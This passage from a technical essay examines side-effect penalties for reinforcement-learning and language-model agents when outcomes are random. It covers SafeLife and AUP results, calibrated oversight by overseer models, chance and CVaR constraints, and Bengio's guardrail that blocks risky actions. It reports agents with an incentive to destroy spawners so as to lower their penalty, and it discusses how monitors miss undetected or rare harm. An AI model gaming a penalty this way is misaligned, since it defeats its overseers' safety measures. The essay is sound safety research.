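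Under a penalty on expected change, the agent would still gain by destroying the spawner, because a forecast of 40 yellow cells is penalised as much as 40 real ones. The problem comes from the starting-state baseline, which counts everything the spawner produces as a change.

Agents didn't always act on this incentive, however. In the building task with spawners, weights of 0.5 and 1.0 left yellow disruption at 0.09 and 0.10, while performance fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and 0.29. One possible reason is that removal agents get more practice at destroying cells, because their task rewards it. In the removal task, destroying a spawner was three times as valuable at a weight of 1.5 as at 0.5, yet at 1.5 the agent did almost nothing. An agent that has learned to stay idle may never discover that destroying spawners would lower its penalty.

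### Noise and unfinished levels

The penalty did the most harm in the navigation task, where the only reward is for reaching the exit. Agents completed 64.0% of levels without a penalty, 6.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 3.4% with a weight of 0.2. The penalty didn't make them safer either, since green disruption rose from 0.62 without it to 0.65 and 0.75 at those weights. The agents had no memory and often got stuck in loops, which helps to explain why even those without a penalty failed on over a third of the levels.

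One of the two reasons Partnership on AI gives for the collapse is that noise from the penalty drowned out the reward. Suppose 50 cells are empty at the start, and each is then alive half the time, independently at every step. The difference in the number of changed cells between one step and the next has a standard deviation of 5. At a penalty weight of 0.1, this adds noise of about 0.5 to the reward at each step, while the exit is worth only 1 point for the whole level.

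Penalising the expected change would reduce this variation only partly, lowering the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35 in the same example. Averaging removes the randomness of the next step but not the randomness already present in the current board. For example, a board with unusually many yellow cells will probably have fewer at the next step, which produces a negative penalty. The remaining variation depends only on the current board, so an agent can learn to allow for it.

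The other reason is that the training treated successive levels as one continuing game. Spawners fill the board soon after each new level begins, causing a burst of penalties that the agent can avoid by staying on the old level. This may also explain the removal task, where the agent with a weight of 0.5 earned 70% of the points but took nearly all of the 1,000 steps. Using the expected penalty would not help here, because the average burst would be just as large.

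### Attainable utility in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, one of which had spawners. The earlier gridworld tests had assigned a random reward to every state, which was impractical in SafeLife because a task has billions of states. Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random play to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used that number as the reward for one auxiliary goal.

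A second network learned over a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. The researchers then fixed that network and trained the agent on its real task with the usual AUP penalty. If the network's estimates are accurate, growth that would happen anyway largely cancels out when the penalty compares an action with a no-op.

They also tested a "naive" penalty on the difference between the current board and the starting one, much like the penalty in SafeLife 1.0. Here is how both compared with PPO agents that had no penalty:

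| Task | AUP side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP reward, relative to no penalty | Naive penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, still, easy | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Building, still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Removal, still, easy | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

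The naive penalty was often the safer of the two on still levels, where the agent causes every change. On levels with spawners, the agent trained with the naive penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The AUP agent earned more than the agent without a penalty and needed 67% as many steps. Turner and colleagues suggest that the AUP penalty may have guided the agent towards useful behaviour early in training, which would explain the higher reward.

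The AUP agent's safety is less clear. The side-effect score counted only green cells, so it doesn't show whether the agent destroyed spawners. AUP gives the agent less reason to do so, because it doesn't penalise leaving a spawner alone. But the yellow patterns disappeared without affecting SafeLife's own safety score, so a score for green cells is weak evidence about the rest of the board. Turner and colleagues also tested their agents on the same sets of eight levels used in training, and the agents in the spawner task had spent their first two million steps on levels without spawners.

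The experiment provides little evidence about whether gains and losses from random outcomes cancel under AUP. Cancellation should be less likely with more auxiliary goals, but agents with four or eight goals did worse than those with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They varied the number of goals only on easy building levels without spawners, so the comparison doesn't test cancellation between random outcomes.

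Comparing AUP with the naive penalty cannot show whether it is better to penalise expected or realised change, because the two penalties also use different baselines and deviation measures. AUP's stepwise baseline alone could account for much of its advantage.

### Later experiments

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, kept the side-effect signal out of the main agent's reward. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then penalised a second agent, which did the task, when its action probabilities differed from the first agent's. For comparison, they trained another agent with a side-effect penalty, weighted by 0.3, subtracted directly from its reward at each step. In a removal task where patterns changed by themselves, the agent with the direct penalty caused little damage but failed at the task, while the agents trained by the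 new method succeeded at it.

This fits the explanation based on noise. The cautious agent learns from many noisy penalties, and its action probabilities don't change sharply after a single random outcome, so the task agent receives a steadier signal. But the evidence is mixed. In the building task, the direct penalty did about as well as a version of the method that reused a cautious agent trained on still levels. Miret and colleagues also reported results for the best policy found so far on the test levels, which may overstate the performance of every method they compared.

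Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, a later version of the benchmark, includes random patterns in all three of its tasks and combines the results into one score:

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

A perfect agent scores close to 100 and an idle one scores zero. Because of the spawners, even a perfect agent may record side effects of up to about 0.03, which would lower its score by 6 points. Practised humans reach the low to mid 90s. Learning agents have done much worse. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* reports that after six million training steps, they still needed around 800 steps on the building task and earned about 0.3 of the reward. Poor results with a penalty may therefore be due to weak agents as well as a bad penalty.

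Recent experiments with language-model agents have studied penalties and chance, but have not tested agents trained with impact penalties in random environments. *RLVP* (2026) penalises undesirable steps on the way to a result. When the penalty was the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every run, much as SafeLife agents with heavy penalties stopped working. *RLVP* advises designers to penalise only what an agent does, never what it fails to do. SafeLife's starting-state penalty went against this advice because it penalised agents for failing to stop the spawners.

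In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language-model agents play five small gridworlds. Side effects and chance appear in different gridworlds. In the one that tests side effects, pushing a box into a corner earns the agent 2 points of visible reward but loses it 10 points that it can't see. Another has a square with a 50% chance of freezing the agent, and a third has an item that makes 90% of the agent's later actions random.

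*The Helpful Agent Problem* comes closer to studying feedback on realised harm. Besides penalising harmful favours, it gave agents automatic reports of errors that their earlier edits had caused for other teams. One version of the reports listed the edited files, and another identified the exact code responsible. The reports seemed to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so, but the experiment did not compare the reports with forecasts of harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses forecasts and outcomes together, so it doesn't compare them as alternatives either.

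### A direct test

The following direct test is a proposal based on the earlier results, not a published experiment. It would keep the task, baseline, deviation measure, penalty weight and learning algorithm the same and vary only how the penalty is calculated. One group of agents would be penalised for the realised change, another for the expected size of the change, and a third for the change in expectation. The third group would show how much the results depend on averaging outcomes before measuring the change.

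The test should start in a room small enough for the designer to know every probability. Agents that plan with a perfect model should behave identically under the first two charges, apart from ties. If they don't, the code has a mistake. Learning agents could then face the earlier choice between the long route and the risky route, which breaks 2,000 vases once in 1,000 trips. If each agent tries the risky route 500 times, about 61% of those with realised charges should learn to prefer it, while agents with correct expected charges should avoid it. Twenty training runs per group would be enough to detect this gap, but telling 50% from 60% would take nearly 400 runs per group.

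The designer should judge the agents by the true average damage of the routes they choose, not by the number of vases they break in a few test episodes.

SafeLife could then show whether the results hold in a more complex world. Varying the baseline as well as the charge would separate the two explanations for the original failures:

| Baseline | Realised charge | Expected size of change |
|---|---|---|
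| Starting state | Reason to destroy spawners, noisy rewards | Same reason to destroy spawners, less noise |
| Stepwise inaction with shared luck | No charge for normal spawning | No charge for normal spawning |

To calculate the expected penalty, the program could copy the board before each step and simulate 100 possible next steps, each with and without the agent's action, using the same random spawning both times. Five million training steps would need a billion simulated updates, which would take about 56 hours on one processor core at 5,000 updates per second. This method is meant for comparing penalty rules, since a real agent would rarely have such a simulator.

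The agents should play levels they have not seen before, and the score should cover every colour of cell and count the surviving spawners. Each setting also needs many separate training runs, because playing ten games on each of 100 levels measures one trained agent precisely but does not show how an agent from another run would perform.

A final round of experiments could clip large penalties. The penalties for realised and expected change would then no longer have the same average, so any gap between agents trained with one and agents trained with the other could persist however long they train. Without clipping, the gap should shrink as the agents gain experience.

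## Can observed outcomes correct a penalty on expected change?

Observed outcomes can correct a penalty on expected change if losses happen often enough to learn from and someone detects them. The correction controls the average rate of loss but does little about rare disasters, because a long run without losses makes the agent less cautious.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, proposes a method of this kind called Calibrated Collective Oversight. A main agent gives each available action a utility score, U. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score the same actions before the agent acts. As in AUP, the penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for a safe baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

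U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a)

The system then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight λ:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. Suppose η is 0.1 and α is 5%. A loss of 1 raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel the increase from one loss, so λ stays level if one step in 20 causes a loss.

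### The guarantee

The update rule comes from Conformal Decision Theory, a framework that Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed for robots and other systems that act on imperfect predictions. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT)

The average loss can stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising. But at some level, λ̄, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by departing from the baseline action. The agent then takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, and λ falls. So λ can never exceed λ̄ + η, and

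average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

If λ starts at 0 and λ̄ is 0.8, the extra term is 9/T, which is 9 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.9 after 1,000.

This limit applies to the realised losses in every run, even if the probabilities are wrong or an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It requires bounded losses, a baseline action that causes no loss, and a positive penalty for every other action, since no weight can deter an action whose penalty is zero. Lekeufack and colleagues relax the baseline condition, requiring only that their decision rules be "eventually safe", which means that cautious settings bring the average loss down within a fixed number of steps. A robot that needs a moment to change course can meet this condition. The car on the winding road still fails it if its cautious setting is to do nothing.

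They tested the rule in a simulation based on recorded pedestrian movements. A robot planned its path by weighing progress towards its goal against distance from the pedestrians' predicted positions, and the rule adjusted that weight using the actual distances. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The robot avoided collisions when the step size was large enough, but with a step size near zero the weight hardly changed and the robot hit people. A robot can also meet the target and still hit someone, because the target is only an average.

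### What a single weight can correct

Adjusting the weight λ can correct a forecast that is wrong by the same factor for every action, but not one that ranks the actions wrongly. If every penalty is ten times too small, making λ ten times as large leads to the same choices as the correct penalties would.

In the earlier case, an accident on the short route breaks fifty vases, and the forecast puts the chance of an accident at 1% when it is actually 10%. The penalties are 1 for the long route and 0.5 for the short one. Suppose these fifty are all the vases in the room, and someone replaces the broken ones after every crossing. Each route has a utility of 3, and staying put has a utility of 0. The loss is the share of vases broken, and the target is 0.05.

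The long route would meet the target, with a loss of 0.02 each time. But the short route has the lower penalty, so the robot prefers it at every positive λ. When λ reaches 6, the robot stays put until λ drifts back below 6, then takes the short route again. In the long run, it crosses about half the time and breaks an average of 2.5 vases per step, whereas on the long route it could have crossed every time and broken only one per step. The average loss is on target throughout, and the guarantee holds. This example follows from the update rule but is not in the paper.

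Overman and Bayati prove that the agent avoids all harmful actions once λ reaches B/κ, where B is the most utility it could gain over the baseline action and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. In the fifty-vase room, this threshold is 3/0.5 = 6. If the overseers barely notice one kind of harm, κ is small, and λ may have to be so high that the agent also gives up harmless actions.

### The MACHIAVELLI experiment

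Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players choose between reaching their goals and behaving ethically. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about five available actions for utility. Five overseers running on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the ethical violations in each action. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with η at 0.1 and λ starting at 0.

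| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates were close to their targets. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the strictest target. With a target of 15%, the agent lost no reward in the game *Hero of Kendrickstone* but about a fifth of it in *Pendragon Rising*. In a separate code-editing experiment, the share of harmful changes that the system accepted also stayed close to the target.

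The MACHIAVELLI test was easier than real use would be. The same count of violations determined both the baseline action and the loss, so the system already had the information needed to avoid every violation when it chose an action. The loss also depended on which action the agent chose, not on how a risky action turned out. The experiment therefore tests whether λ settles at a suitable level, but provides little evidence about how well the method works when outcomes are random.

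Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a gridworld where wildlife appears at random and is more common in summer than in winter. Entering an occupied cell counted as a loss of 1. Over five runs of 1,000 steps, both agents caused a loss on about 23% of steps, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight agent. But the loss was 1 however much wildlife was in the cell. In two shorter runs, one in each season, total harm was 116 with the adjustable weight and 107 with the fixed one.

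### Catastrophes and undetected harm

The guarantee limits the average loss, and a single loss can't exceed 1. If any accident counts as a loss of 1, breaking two thousand vases raises λ by 0.095, the same amount as breaking one.

A designer could instead define the loss as the share of two thousand vases broken, with a target of one vase per step, or 0.0005. A disaster that broke them all would then take about 2,000 safe steps to offset, so large accidents would count in proportion to their size. But the guarantee would still allow too much, because with λ̄ at 0.8 as before, total loss could exceed the target by up to 9, or nine complete disasters.

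Safe periods also reduce the penalty. With the original settings, 160 steps without a loss lower λ from 0.8 to zero. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening at each step, there is an 85% chance that it won't happen in that time, so the penalty will usually have reached zero before the first disaster. Unless the designer stops λ at zero, it then becomes negative, and the agent receives a bonus for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and describe it as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

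The rule can't respond to harm that nobody detects. If the sensors catch only half of all losses, the rule will hold the detected rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. This error doesn't shrink over time, because it always goes in the same direction. Other faults in the feedback matter less. Over T steps, the effect of random errors that average zero shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and a delay of up to D steps adds only D/T to the limit on the average loss.

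A designer who doesn't want the agent to learn from real damage can set the level of caution before deployment. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version that uses n past or simulated cases and picks the boldest setting whose average loss in them is at most

α − (1 − α)/n

Even with a perfect record, the designer needs at least 19 cases for a target of 5% and at least 1,999 for a target of 0.05%. The expected loss in the next case is then within the target, provided the new case comes from the same source as the old ones and bolder settings never reduce the loss.

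*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also calibrates in advance, but limits how far a new policy can depart from one already known to be safe. It caps the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The calibration data determine this cap. The new policy therefore can't take an action that the safe policy never takes, however promising it looks.

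### Settling part of the difference afterwards

Another option is to keep the weight fixed and correct the charge itself. The designer subtracts a forecast charge F when the agent acts. After the outcome, the designer adjusts the charge by a fraction k of the difference between the realised charge C and the forecast:

total charge = F + k · (C − F) = (1 − k) · F + k · C

No published impact penalty appears to use this rule. If the forecast is right, k does not affect the average penalty, and a smaller k only reduces the noise. If the forecast is wrong, the average penalty moves a fraction k of the way towards the correct value.

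In the fifty-vase room, the forecast charge for the short route is 0.5 and the true average damage is 5. At a price of 1 per vase, the total charge for the short route is:

| Share settled afterwards (k) | Average charge | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |

The long route always has a charge of 1, so settling a fifth of the difference is enough to make it the better choice, and the resulting charge has a fifth of the noise of a fully realised one. But the settlement helps only if the agent learns from the charges it receives. An agent that plans with the faulty forecast expects the settlement to average zero, so it keeps taking the short route.

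Partial settlement can also reduce a large charge to below a cap. In the ten-vase room, if the forecast is right and k is 0.4, the charge is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 after an accident and 0.6 otherwise. Both are below a cap of 5, and the average charge is still 1.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

A penalty on average damage is the same for both routes past the ten vases, so a designer who wants the robot to avoid the short route can limit the worst outcomes instead.

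A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad result. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) it has the form

P(C > L) ≤ ε

where C is the total cost, L is the most the designer will accept, and ε is the allowed probability of exceeding it. If L is five vases and ε is 5%, the robot has to take the long route. If ε is 10%, it can take either, and this would still be true if an accident broke ten thousand vases. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) criticises hard thresholds for this reason, because they don't distinguish moderate losses from extreme ones.

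A chance constraint usually covers a whole run, so the risk the agent can still take depends on what has already happened. For example, two crossings by the short route have a 19% chance of at least one accident. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the agent's policy depend on both the current state and information about the run so far.

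An agent can also use up its allowed failures on purpose. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time at the lowest cost. Under the usual method, the robot sometimes gave up on a delivery because a failed run had a low cost. When they counted only the cost of successful runs, the average cost of those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7. Ignoring the cost of failed runs makes sense for something like battery charge, which no longer matters once a drone has crashed. It would be a mistake for an impact penalty, because the penalty would then ignore the damage done in those runs.

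Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the damage into account. It is the average of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share q of all outcomes:

CVaR_q(C) = (1/q) · ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − q to u = 1

where Q(u) is the lowest level of damage that a share u of outcomes does not exceed. For the ten vases:

| Outcomes included | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| All (the ordinary average) | 1 | 1 |
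| Worst 20% | 1 | 5 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 10 |

The designer has to apply CVaR to the possible realised charges, because with expected charges both routes would score 1 in every row.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard methods for keeping an agent's average safety cost within a budget, to measure how far an average can hide bad outcomes. Several of these methods raise the weight on the cost when the average is too high, much as Calibrated Collective Oversight does. On three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, the worst 10% of episodes had average costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the agents also exceeded the budget on average. The clearest example of an average hiding bad outcomes was a method with an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst 10% of episodes.

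Stricter constraints, including some based on CVaR, didn't solve the problem in navigation. The agents' reward fell towards zero, while the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130. On two locomotion tasks, however, several methods brought the worst 10% within the budget and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. By the same reasoning, a limit on the worst side effects will work only if the agent can reliably do its task without much damage.

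### Blocking actions that look too risky

A designer can also rely entirely on forecasts and block any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes using one AI system as a guardrail for another in this way.

The result depends on what counts as harm. If harm means any broken vase, a 20% threshold blocks the long route and allows the short one. If harm means more than five broken vases, a 5% threshold does the opposite. Risks below the threshold can also add up. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, have about a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk at 10%, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.4%.

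Like the pessimistic agent described earlier, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the plausible theory of the world that predicts the highest risk. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and put the risk of an action at 1%, 2% and 30%. The weighted average risk is 4.2%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action if it used the average. If it treats the third theory as plausible, it uses 30% and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true risk is no higher than this cautious estimate, as long as the correct theory is among those considered and the plausibility test is loose enough.

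They tried the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten options and died if its reward went above a certain level. When the guardrail treated many theories as plausible, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When it treated few as plausible, the agent died often, and the estimates for actions with a true risk of 50% were usually too low.

Blocking also restricts what the system can learn. If the estimate is too low, the agent will eventually cause harm, which reveals the error, but if it is too high, the guardrail blocks the action and nobody finds out what would have happened. Calibrated Collective Oversight avoids this problem by lowering λ after safe steps so that the agent tries such actions again, but the method has to accept some losses.

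*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version of the guardrail, in which the system abstains if acting would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with abstaining. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, so for small risks the rule depends on the relative increase. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the system could raise the risk from 50% to 73% but not from one in a million to three in a million. An expected charge would treat the first increase as far more serious.

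The paper's safety argument covers the risk that the predictor develops goals of its own and misleads people. It does not cover prediction errors caused by too little data or computing power, so the guardrail can still allow an action whose side effects the predictor does not predict.
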